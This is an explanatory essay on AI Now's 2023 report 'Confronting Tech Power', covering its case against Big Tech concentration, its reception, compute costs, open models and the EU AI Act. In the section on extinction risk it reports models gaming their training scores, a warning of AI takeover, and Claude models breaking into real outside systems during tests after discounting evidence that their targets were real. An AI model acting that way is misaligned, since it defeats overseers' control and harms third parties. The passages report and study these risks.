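# AI Now's 2023 report "Confronting Tech Power" and its case against concentration in AI

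## The report, its authors and its reception in 2023

*2023 Landscape*, by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West (2023), is a 103-page report on the hold that large technology companies have over artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization in New York, published it on 11 April 2023 under the subtitle *Confronting Tech Power*. Kak and Myers West argue that the core problem of AI is the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry, and that faulty and discriminatory AI products are only the visible part of this problem. Their main target is "Big Tech", their shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, sometimes with a few others such as Uber or Twitter. They argue that AI depends on these companies because of their advantages in data, computing power and geopolitical standing. Most of their proposals concern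 the United States, though they often draw lessons from the European Union.

### AI Now and the Federal Trade Commission

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded a research group at Google, launched AI Now at New York University in November 2017. It grew out of a symposium on the near-term social effects of AI that the Obama White House organized in 2016. In its 2017 report, the institute called for an end to "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, in fields such as criminal justice and welfare. In April 2018 it published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, under which a public agency would disclose an AI system and let outside experts examine its effects. By 2023 the institute had become less enthusiastic about such assessments, and in "Confronting Tech Power" Kak and Myers West count them among the measures that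 take up too much of policymakers' energy.

Foundations pay for most of this work. *AI Now Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, which tracks advocacy groups and their donors, lists the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network among the backers as of June 2024. Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave money in earlier years. AI Now's current policy is to refuse money from companies whose products it examines.

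On 19 November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that Whittaker, Kak and Myers West would join the agency as advisers on AI. The FTC placed them in an "informal AI Strategy Group" alongside its technologists. Kak had a background in law and internet policy, including time at Mozilla. Myers West had a doctorate in communication and had studied the history and political economy of the technology industry. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign of closer regulatory attention to technologies such as facial recognition.

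The FTC was an unusual vantage point because it both enforces competition law and protects consumers, including their privacy. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops companies from gaining or guarding market power by unfair means. In the United States it rests mainly on three statutes. The Sherman Act forbids monopolization and agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing between rivals. The Clayton Act lets the authorities challenge mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. In her later testimony to the Senate, *The New Invisible Hand*, Myers West (2023) counts all three among the tools already available against harmful uses of AI.

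Privacy law governs what information organizations may collect about people, for what purpose, how long they may keep it and with whom they may share it. The EU has a general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United States had no federal counterpart in 2023 and relied on state laws, statutes for particular kinds of data and cases that the FTC brought one at a time. In one such case, which Myers West describes, the agency penalized Amazon for keeping recordings of children's voices indefinitely to improve its Alexa assistant.

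Myers West worked on both competition and consumer protection cases. She and Kak write that their time in government clarified the path for their later work, and two features of the report fit that remark. They treat AI companies as businesses already subject to existing law, so that lawmakers can build on current statutes. They also argue that researchers and journalists had documented the harms of AI thoroughly enough, and that the remaining job was to remedy them. They therefore wrote for people who could file a case, draft a bill or organize a workplace.

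### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, in November 2022, during the advisers' last month at the FTC. By the following March, many people who had paid little attention to the subject considered it urgent. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, issued an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Platformer newsletter article *The AI industry really should slow down a little* describes the preceding weeks, when technology platforms were cutting their AI ethics teams, OpenAI was connecting GPT-4 to outside services, and a leaked language model from Meta was soon running on someone's laptop. Kak and Myers West distanced themselves from the letter, citing it as an example of the anxiety that, as much as the excitement, makes large models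 look like a historic turning point.

On 31 March Italy's privacy regulator became the first authority to ban ChatGPT. It used data protection law, since no European law on AI was yet in force. The European Commission had proposed one, the AI Act, on 21 April 2021, but Meyer (2023) reported in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* that it was still going through the legislative process nearly two years later. The Act had yet to reach the "trilogue", which *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023) explains as the final negotiation between the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member governments. Legislators had not settled how the Act would treat "general-purpose AI", the EU's term for models such as ChatGPT's that have no single intended use. In Washington, the White House was looking at audits of AI products already on the market. Kak and Myers West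 could therefore hope to reach officials in both places before they had made up their minds.

### Chapters and priorities

Eight chapters cover large AI models, the data advantage, algorithmic audits, the surveillance of workers, antitrust, biometric surveillance, digital trade agreements and the rivalry between the United States and China, and three shorter "spotlights" deal with data minimization (limits on what companies may collect and keep), financial capital and the climate costs of Big Tech. From this material Kak and Myers West draw four strategic priorities:

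1. Put the burden on companies. A firm should have to show that it complies with the law and does no harm, so that the public and regulators need not go looking for damage afterwards. The models here are food, medicine and finance, where, the authors say, repeated crises produced a consensus that firms must demonstrate they are mitigating harm. Some uses they would bar in every case. Employers, for example, should never use software that claims to detect workers' emotions.
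2. Join up policy fields. Companies profit when officials handle privacy, competition and labour separately, since a measure that helps in one field may do damage in another. Tools can also travel between fields. Italy's regulator reached ChatGPT through data protection law, and at about the same time an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against automated firing and opaque algorithmic pay in a case about Uber and Ola drivers.
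3. Spot proposals that industry has hollowed out. When campaigners demanded bans on facial recognition, several companies stopped resisting regulation and began to support mild versions of it. Washington State passed a law with Microsoft's backing that prescribed audits and consultation, where many advocates had wanted to stop the police from using the technology at all.
4. Look beyond legislation. Kak and Myers West regard worker organizing as one of the most effective ways to change what technology companies do. They also point to shareholders: the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, used shareholder proposals at Microsoft to seek a ban on selling facial recognition to government bodies and a review of the company's lobbying.

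Only the demand about the burden of proof is a policy in the ordinary sense. The rest is advice to campaigners and officials on how to work, and "Confronting Tech Power" does not follow all of it. The report's table of "windows for action", which lists its first priorities, consists almost entirely of laws to pass or enforce and trade clauses to resist, and does not include union drives or shareholder votes.

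### Reception

Much of the early coverage repeated the report's thesis without assessing it. *AI Now Institute Releases 2023 Landscape Report* (2023), on the library news site infoDOCKET, reproduced the authors' own summary on the day of publication. Smith (2023), in *2023 landscape*, gave a similar outline on AIhub a day later, and *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023), from NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers, listed the four priorities. A newspaper columnist writing about the Hollywood writers' strike, which began in May, drew on two of the report's recurring claims, that AI relies on resources a handful of companies own and that nothing about it is inevitable. The AI Now Institute's *Your boss wants AI to replace you* reprints the passage.

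Myers West made the report's case in interviews. In April she told Fox News, for *AI concentrating more power in Big Tech's hands, NYU researchers warn*, that any meaningful reform of AI would have to tackle Big Tech's market advantage through competition and privacy rules. MIT Technology Review spoke to her the same month, and in the AI Now Institute's extract, *Generative AI risks concentrating Big Tech's power*, she describes a new cycle of hype as a rare opening for lawmakers. On 28 April she was the guest on *The Triforce of Corporate Power in AI* (2023), an episode of the podcast This Machine Kills, whose hosts called the report "excellent". That spring she also wrote an opinion piece for the Financial Times with Kak's help, *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI*, which urged regulators to act on the cloud market and on Microsoft's attempt to restrict rival chatbots'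 access to its search data.

Fewer people engaged with the argument, and critical reviews of the report are scarce. The headline of a Vox article on 12 April called it a "realistic roadmap". Fox News ran Myers West's remarks alongside those of Peter St. Onge, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, who said that regulation tends to kill jobs and that he would rather see Silicon Valley than the Chinese Communist Party in charge of AI. St. Onge was speaking about AI in general and did not address the report's evidence, but his remark about China is a good example of the reasoning that Kak and Myers West criticize when they write about geopolitical advantage. A guest in ZNetwork's *AI Expert*, an interview about AI safeguards, agreed with AI Now that systems already in use need fixing but thought the risk of losing control of AI was also real.

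Later responses took up the wider case. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* discusses a follow-up article of December 2023, in which Kak, Myers West and Whittaker wrote that Big Tech owns AI, and similarly describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as landlords who control access to the technology. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, did not review the report but reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. It saw little reason for competition authorities to force radical change, because there were so many promising start-ups and the large firms competed so strongly with each other. The most hostile comment concerned the authors' careers. In June 2024 the Daily Wire, a right-of-centre outlet that InfluenceWatch cites, alleged that groups with funding from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, had used their influence to place staff in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The allegation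 may be relevant to the authors' praise for Khan's FTC, but it has no bearing on whether a few companies control the chips and the data.

Between June and October 2023, Nature, the Washington Post and The Hill all quoted Kak or Myers West, usually on technology executives' influence over Congress or the chance to legislate early. These quotations show that the two had become familiar voices in the debate, but not that they influenced any law.

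Policy documents offer little evidence that the report was influential. Kak (2023) cited it in the first footnote of her testimony to a House of Representatives hearing on 18 October, but she was one of its authors. On the same day Myers West (2023), in *AI Now Managing Director Sarah Myers West Gives Remarks*, told the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, that no issue in AI mattered more than concentrated power. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) published an antimonopoly case for AI that month and thanked Myers West for helpful conversations. This shows that they talked to her, but not what the report contributed.

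AI Now's most prominent platform in 2023 was the UK AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, where government leaders met AI company executives. Kak was one of three civil society representatives at the table, according to a press report that the AI Now Institute excerpts as *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. On the first day, civil society groups signed a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), that asked governments to regulate well-established harms instead of concentrating on the most advanced models. On the second day, Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, warned that the push for ever larger models raises demand for Nvidia's chips, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and proprietary data, all of which few companies control. She welcomed the companies' promise to test models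 before release but called it fragile until lawmakers wrote it into regulation. She also pointed to official interest in competition, including an executive order in which President Biden encouraged the FTC to consider rules for AI markets. The order matched the report's agenda, but this does not prove that its drafters used the report.

Myers West testified on 13 December 2023 before the Senate subcommittee on competition policy, speaking for Kak as well. She asked for better-funded enforcement agencies, a federal privacy law with strict limits on data collection, and legislation against the gatekeeper power of large platforms. These proposals were close to those in the April report, and she illustrated them with cases from pricing, wages, lending and housing, among other fields. She told the senators that the insurer Allstate had used an algorithm to find customers who would tolerate higher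 premiums and raised their rates by up to 20 per cent, against 5 per cent for others. She also described Staples's shop prices and RealPage's rent recommendations. None of these three companies belongs to Big Tech, so the pricing cases support her claim that data gives companies power over customers better than they support the report's focus on Big Tech. Her example of Facebook, which had bought the app Onavo and used its users' data to monitor competitors, fits that focus more closely. She also argued that the large technology firms drive such practices everywhere, because their business model depends on surveilling consumers.

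## The argument that AI concentrates corporate power

Kak and Myers West do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to five steps:

1. Competitive AI requires large amounts of data and computing power, along with scarce specialists who can use them well.
2. A few companies, most of them in Big Tech, control these resources.
3. Talk of an AI race with China shields those companies from regulation.
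4. Control of AI gives them economic and political power.
5. Policy on AI should therefore start with concentration.

The claim about computing power has held up best since 2023. The claim about data fits chatbots less well than it fits advertising, and the conclusion depends on which dangers of AI one judges most serious.

### The data advantage

Kak and Myers West write that the companies with the widest and deepest view of people's behaviour will have an edge in consumer AI products. Google and Meta hold a lot of behavioural data (records of what people search for, click on, buy and watch), which helps them build systems that choose advertisements or recommend videos.

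Developers train large language models mainly on text from websites, books and code repositories, much of which a new company can also copy. OpenAI built ChatGPT without owning a search engine, a social network or an app store. Kak and Myers West do not explain how having more data on users' clicks gives a company an advantage in obtaining text.

Kak and Myers West's best example of a company using data against its rivals is Microsoft, which licenses data from its Bing search engine to smaller search companies. In March 2023 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had threatened to restrict this data for customers who used it to build competing AI search tools. The episode shows how a large company can put pressure on rivals that cannot easily replace what it sells them. But the data is an index of web pages, not a record of anyone's behaviour, and they list the case under computing power.

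Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) gave a better answer in *Artificial Power*, the institute's next landscape report. They call it a mistake to treat data as plentiful just because so much of it is public. In their view, the scarce data are those that people have carefully selected or rated, or whose accuracy someone can vouch for. This is plausible, but it changes the claim. A company can pay people to produce such data, so the advantage goes to whoever has money, whether or not they have spent years tracking consumers. FTC staff left the question open in January 2025, listing the effect of large in-house datasets and licensing deals among the subjects for future study.

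### Computing power and its price

Kak and Myers West argue that only the richest companies can afford to build and run large models, because chips and data centres are expensive and large operators use them more efficiently. They add that few specialists know how to get the most out of the hardware. As a sign that hardware is scarce, they note that even Microsoft was rationing servers among its AI teams to keep enough for GPT-4.

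"Confronting Tech Power" cites two cost estimates. The first, $20 million to train PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, comes from the researcher Lennart Heim and covers only computing. The second, $3 million a month to run ChatGPT, comes from a Twitter post by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein, who called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and assumed that every machine was always busy and handled one request at a time. Neither figure shows that only Big Tech could compete. A well-funded start-up could find $20 million for a single model, though a university would struggle to.

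Later figures support the argument more strongly. The FTC reported that cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2025. That is a thousand times Heim's estimate of PaLM's training cost. Brennan and colleagues report that large technology companies spent over $180 billion on data centres and related infrastructure in 2024, and that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025.

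Epoch AI (September 2026), in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. A hospital or small software company that needs a good model, but not necessarily the best, can therefore choose among many suppliers. Kak and Myers West had warned that the power of language models might stay with a few Big Tech firms even if costs fell, but that has not happened for these buyers.

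At the frontier, the cost of being first has kept rising, while Epoch AI's estimate concerns the price of matching an existing level of performance. Raschka compared public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Big Tech also makes open-weight models, and the best American one, about six months behind, is Amazon's Ergo.

Brennan and colleagues argue that cheaper AI will not weaken the cloud companies. If computing power stays scarce, Amazon, Microsoft and Google profit because they control the supply. If models become more efficient, costs fall and demand grows. They apply this reasoning to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model unsettled stock markets in January 2025. The argument is reasonable as a forecast of cloud revenue, but it makes the thesis hard to test, since both high and low prices count in its favour. A fairer test would be whether customers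 move their work to smaller cloud companies or to their own machines. Brennan and colleagues' one piece of evidence on this point is that CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, was heavily in debt and depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft, with which it was trying to compete.

Economists who have studied the market mostly share the concern about concentration, but for different reasons. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers but expect economies of scale to favour the largest. Training a model is a huge fixed cost, so a company that spreads it over more customers can charge less. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, examine what a newcomer needs besides a good model, such as specialized infrastructure. They predict that established companies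 will use their control of these assets to confine newcomers to subordinate roles. They also suggest that open models might survive because one technology giant gives them away to hurt the others. The Centre for European Reform is more optimistic, with confidence in start-ups and in rivalry between the large firms. Vipra's agreement with AI Now is not fully independent evidence, as the institute thanked Vipra for help with both landscape reports.

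### Are start-ups still "barnacles"?

Kak and Myers West describe AI start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". They mean that start-ups rent their servers from the large companies and usually compete to be bought by one of them.

The prediction about takeovers was wrong for the companies that matter most. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and no Big Tech company has bought Anthropic or OpenAI. Investors already valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion when Brennan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025. The prediction fits Inflection AI somewhat better. Inflection was a promising challenger in early 2023, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, later left to run Microsoft's consumer AI division.

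The report was right about renting servers. In January 2024 the FTC used its power to demand confidential information from companies to study three partnerships, Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff found that the cloud companies had received equity, some rights to a share of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers got discounted computing power and promised in return to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services, so part of the investment flowed back to the investors. Staff also warned that switching cloud companies could take a long time, because software written for one kind of AI chip may not run on another.

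These arrangements let the cloud companies see confidential plans for chips, development methods and customer revenue while they sell AI models of their own. One of the companies called the information a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. Khan said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive other start-ups of what they need to compete.

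But the same documents show that the cloud companies need the start-ups. One cloud company wrote that it risked missing the chance to develop important technology if it waited for its own models to mature, and that a partnership would let it learn faster. By 2025 Brennan and colleagues were describing "mutual dependence". Microsoft was entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and could obstruct OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, while OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would deny Microsoft OpenAI's most advanced technology.

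The two companies renegotiated in October 2025. Microsoft announced in "The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership" that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, which left OpenAI freer to choose other suppliers even though it had committed far more money to Microsoft. OpenAI now looks more like a large tenant than a barnacle, which is closer to The Nation's image of Silicon Valley landlords.

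In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), FTC staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and they acknowledged that the study was too narrow for a complete economic analysis. They mostly described the partnerships' possible effects on competition and did not measure the actual effects. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who soon became chair, dissented in part. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he stressed AI's promise for innovation and for the productivity of American workers.

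### The race with China

The third advantage is political. Kak and Myers West argue that governments have come to see AI companies as national assets in a contest with China, and that the companies use this status to resist regulation. Their chapter on the subject applies this argument to three fields.

In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In September 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling antitrust bills in the House of Representatives a threat to national security. Twelve former security officials then made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to Big Tech. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that a proposed federal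 privacy law could hold American companies back in the AI race. In industrial policy, a federal plan to give researchers access to computing power would probably have meant renting it from the same few cloud companies.

This is good evidence that companies and their allies used the argument, but much weaker evidence that it worked. The antitrust bills failed, but Kak and Myers West do not show that fear of China was the reason. They also report counterevidence. President Biden's 2021 order on competition rejected the idea that the United States should tolerate monopolies at home to answer foreign ones, and China was itself fining Alibaba and Tencent.

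An argument can be true even when a company has an interest in it. Kak and Myers West spend more time on who promotes the idea of a race with China than on whether regulation would help Chinese developers. Kimi's three-month lag suggests that the competition is real, but we can't tell from it whether a privacy law or a breakup would change the result.

Since 2023, the China argument has protected the companies better against new rules on AI than against lawsuits under old competition law. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the Trump administration continued the cases against Google and Meta. Controls on chip exports to China also hurt Nvidia, so being treated as a strategic asset can cost a company money. But President Trump replaced Biden's order on AI with one that made American "dominance" the goal. In Virginia, Brennan and colleagues report,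 opponents cited national security to defeat a bill that would have required basic transparency about data centres.

### From market power to political power

Kak and Myers West give two main reasons why control of AI gives companies power beyond the technology market. First, employers, lenders, hospitals and schools use AI to make decisions about people, who often do not know it and cannot object. Second, other organizations depend on a few suppliers. A fault at Amazon's cloud service in 2017 disrupted several hospital systems, and during the pandemic many governments relied on Big Tech for basic functions. Governments find it hard to punish such suppliers, which also have ample money for lobbying.

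The argument about dependence is convincing where a customer cannot easily switch providers. The argument about decisions is less closely tied to Big Tech, because small companies can also build harmful systems. Brennan and colleagues describe Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had received almost $4 million in contracts from US immigration enforcement. Between 2018 and 2022, more federal law enforcement agencies used Clearview than any other private supplier of facial recognition. A more competitive market would not have prevented this, and might have produced several similar companies.

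Myers West argued to the Senate that the large firms drive such practices everywhere. That may explain where surveillance as a business came from, but reducing those firms' market share would not remove it. Some of the institute's own proposals, such as a ban on emotion recognition at work, would apply to companies of any size. Concentration is therefore one important cause of the harms that Kak and Myers West describe, but policy can address many of those harms without addressing concentration first.

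### The dispute over extinction risk

Another reason many AI researchers reject the conclusion is that they think losing control of AI, or its misuse, is the greater danger. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and a model may learn to game the scoring instead of doing what people want. As models grow more capable and work with less supervision, people may not notice this in time. Forbes Australia reported in "Sock puppets" (November 2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A small group might also use a capable model to develop a biological weapon.

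This case has force because extinction would be permanent, whereas a government can break up a monopoly after 20 years. Competition policy might even increase the risk of extinction if it left more companies racing each other, since each would have a reason to cut corners on safety.

Brennan and colleagues answer that warnings about all-powerful AI advertise the product and encourage the arms race. Like the civil society groups at the UK summit, they object that concern about future catastrophes drew officials' attention away from existing harms, and they add that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry. They also doubt the warnings' premise about AI's capabilities, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most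 tasks.

The doubts about capability are out of date. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in computer science. The claim that talk of extinction serves the industry also fits poorly with the fight over California's SB 1047, which Brennan and colleagues discuss. The bill would have imposed modest safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and much of the industry fought it until the governor vetoed it. Brennan and colleagues' complaint about voluntary promises is stronger. They point out that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety documentation, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

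"An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their targets were real. People who fear a loss of control over AI can cite the models' recklessness, while AI Now can argue that a company tested a dangerous product on its own terms and exposed outsiders to the consequences.

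Critics of corporate power and people worried about catastrophe agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both distrust voluntary commitments, want outsiders to test advanced models, and think that racing makes companies careless. Brennan and colleagues would bar large general-purpose models from nuclear facilities and military use until they pass traditional safety engineering tests, which many people worried about catastrophe would support. The two groups disagree about market structure, because more developers are better if the main danger is corporate power, while a few closely supervised developers may be safer if it is loss of control, provided that governments can supervise them.

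### What changed in *Artificial Power*

The 2025 report keeps the central thesis and repeats that there is no AI without Big Tech, but its list of important companies now includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI alongside Microsoft, Google and Meta. Brennan and colleagues name the backers of OpenAI and Anthropic to show that the newcomers are not independent.

They also give more weight to control over the routes to customers. As good models become cheap and interchangeable, Microsoft can add AI to its office software, Google to its search page and Apple to its phones. This explains Big Tech's position better than the 2023 emphasis on behavioural data, because it still applies when rivals have equally good models. The discussion of China has moved from lobbying against regulation to subsidies, export controls and public support for data centres. Electricity bills and local opposition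 to data centres, which were marginal in 2023, are now major themes.

The proposed remedies go further too. Brennan and colleagues want to keep cloud companies out of the market for large general-purpose models and to limit, or if necessary ban, their partnerships with AI start-ups. A ban would end the dependence that the FTC documented, but it would also cut off much of the money for frontier training. That loss of funding matters less to Brennan and colleagues because they now argue that nobody can fight the technology industry's power without rejecting its current pursuit of large-scale AI.

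## Large language models, audits and the burden of proof

Brennan and colleagues' hostility to large-scale AI goes back to the chapter on language models in "Confronting Tech Power". In that chapter, Kak and Myers West describe "pathologies of scale", the problems that come with the size of these models. They list the expense that shuts out most developers, the biases that models reproduce from their training data, risks to privacy and security, and heavy energy use. They conclude that regulators should scrutinize these models more closely than other AI, beginning with the companies that build them.

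### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Much of this comes from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Kak and Myers West summarize the paper at length and write that it led Google to force out Gebru and Mitchell, who ran the company's Ethical AI team.

Bender and colleagues argued that training large models produces carbon emissions that do the most harm to poor people, who benefit least from the models. They warned that text from the web underrepresents people who have little internet access or whom harassment has driven offline, and that the datasets are too large for anyone to check properly. They also argued that language models have access to the form of language but not its meaning. They called a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings together words according to how often they occurred together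 in its training data.

The last claim has held up worst as a description of what models can do. In April 2023 Kak and Myers West pointed to chatbots' many failures to give meaningful answers and treated talk of a scientific turning point as marketing. "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Proof-checking software accepts a proof only if every step follows, so text that merely resembles mathematics would fail. Besides training models to predict text, developers now reward them for correct answers, which the 2021 description leaves out.

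Today's models are still unreliable in ways that matter to the people they are used to judge. "Humanity's First Exam" (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when a question counted only if they answered every repeat and close variant correctly. A benefits office needs that consistency because it handles thousands of similar claims.

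The worries about energy, bias and unchecked data apply even if the models are capable. A lender is more likely to rely on a model that usually works, so the model's biases can affect more people. The case for supervising developers is therefore stronger now than when Kak and Myers West made it, though partly because of the models' capability, which they rejected as a reason.

### What counts as open

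Companies that opposed duties on developers often appealed to open source. Kak and Myers West object that this confuses open-source software with access through an application programming interface (API). An open-source licence lets anyone inspect, change and share the code. Many AI companies offer only an API, through which customers can send requests to a model on the company's servers and build products on it, but cannot inspect it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

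Open-weight models such as China's Kimi fall between closed and fully open models. Users can modify the numbers that encode what the model learned, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* explains, but the developer may still keep the training data secret.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Myers West developed the criticism in a 2023 paper, "Open (For Business)", and in a 2024 article in Nature. They accept that openness can make a system easier to inspect, reuse and adapt. But they argue that it does not give anyone the computing power, data or labour needed to build a rival, and that large companies profit from outsiders' work on tools such as Meta's PyTorch. Kak and Myers West had made a similar point about Android. Google ran it more openly than Apple ran its phone software, but still strengthened its hold on the market.

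This argument is convincing about who can build the best models, but less so about who can use a good one, since open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. A company can withdraw a model from its API, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. Any duty to show that an open-weight model is safe therefore has to apply before release.

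### Developer or deployer?

The draft AI Act attached its heaviest duties to "high-risk" uses such as credit and hiring. But if a bank used OpenAI's model to assess loan applications, it was unclear whether OpenAI or the bank should have to meet them.

In September 2022 ten industry associations, led by the Software Alliance (BSA), opposed any legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI. They said it would "severely impact open source development in Europe", and gave the example of a lone programmer who publishes a document-reading tool and is then held liable for uses that nobody could foresee. Kak and Myers West call this a caricature, because the companies with the most at stake were Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In an unofficial paper that leaked a month later, the US government similarly called duties on the original developers very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

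*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) made a more careful case for regulating the deployer. A language model might search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and its developer cannot guarantee that it will be accurate and fair in all these uses. Good design also cannot settle whether a particular product should exist. Rules for developers would also cover models that people use only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

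But Engler argued that, for high-risk uses, deployers could fairly take full responsibility only if developers had to give them the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. Deployers could then test the model inside the finished product, cut parts away or retrain it, all of which is difficult and expensive through an API. Kak and Myers West cite Engler for the view that regulation should fall on deployers, but they leave out this condition, without which the argument doesn't work.

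Kak and Myers West give two reasons for imposing duties on developers. Choices about data and design determine many of the later harms, including bias, and only the developer makes those choices. Developers also profit from licensing their models, so it would be unfair to leave their customers with the whole risk. Kak and Myers West think customers should have duties too. They favour different duties at different stages, and cite a Mozilla paper that argues for joint liability.

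The first reason is stronger, because deployers cannot fix faults they cannot see. Engler's remedy would let deployers see those faults, but few banks or hospitals have the staff to examine a frontier model closely, and Engler admits that distributing models more widely would probably make misuse slightly worse. The security incidents of 2026 are another argument for placing obligations on developers, because Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, when there was no deployer to hold responsible.

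Kak, Myers West and several colleagues put the case to European lawmakers on 13 April 2023 in a brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. More than 50 people and organizations signed it, according to the AI Now Institute. The brief called for rules covering a product's whole life, starting with the first choice of data. HOLO's *AI Experts Release EU Policy Brief* (2023) quotes its warning against "narrow methods of evaluation" that might become a superficial checkbox exercise. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) notes that the brief did not treat open-source AI separately, although the industry's main objection concerned open source.

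The Future of Life Institute (2023) also opposed the developers' position, although Kak and Myers West had criticized its pause letter. It supported the European Parliament's plan to give developers most of the responsibility, because they had the money and knowledge to comply. It added that clear duties would make it easier for customers to switch to European suppliers.

### Article 52a and the final AI Act

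Kak and Myers West wrongly say that Article 52a of the Commission's original 2021 proposal exempted developers of general-purpose AI. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), that article first appeared in a compromise text of 29 November 2021 from Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency. Sidley's *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* also lists an article on general-purpose AI among the changes.

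Their complaint is right in substance. The Commission's proposal regulated systems according to their intended purpose, so it largely missed models without one. The Mozilla Foundation called this a "major loophole" for some of the world's most powerful technology companies. But the wrong attribution hides a change of mind among member governments. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that in May 2022 the French presidency proposed deleting Slovenia's article and covering general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses. Agence Europe reported that the Council's final position kept developers within the law but left the Commission to work out their duties.

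The final Act of 2024 places duties both on developers of general-purpose models and on companies that build or use high-risk products. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what they need to know, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of any model that poses systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that incident reports matter because regulators may otherwise not know that a model is dangerous. These rules are close to what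 Kak and Myers West wanted, but developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

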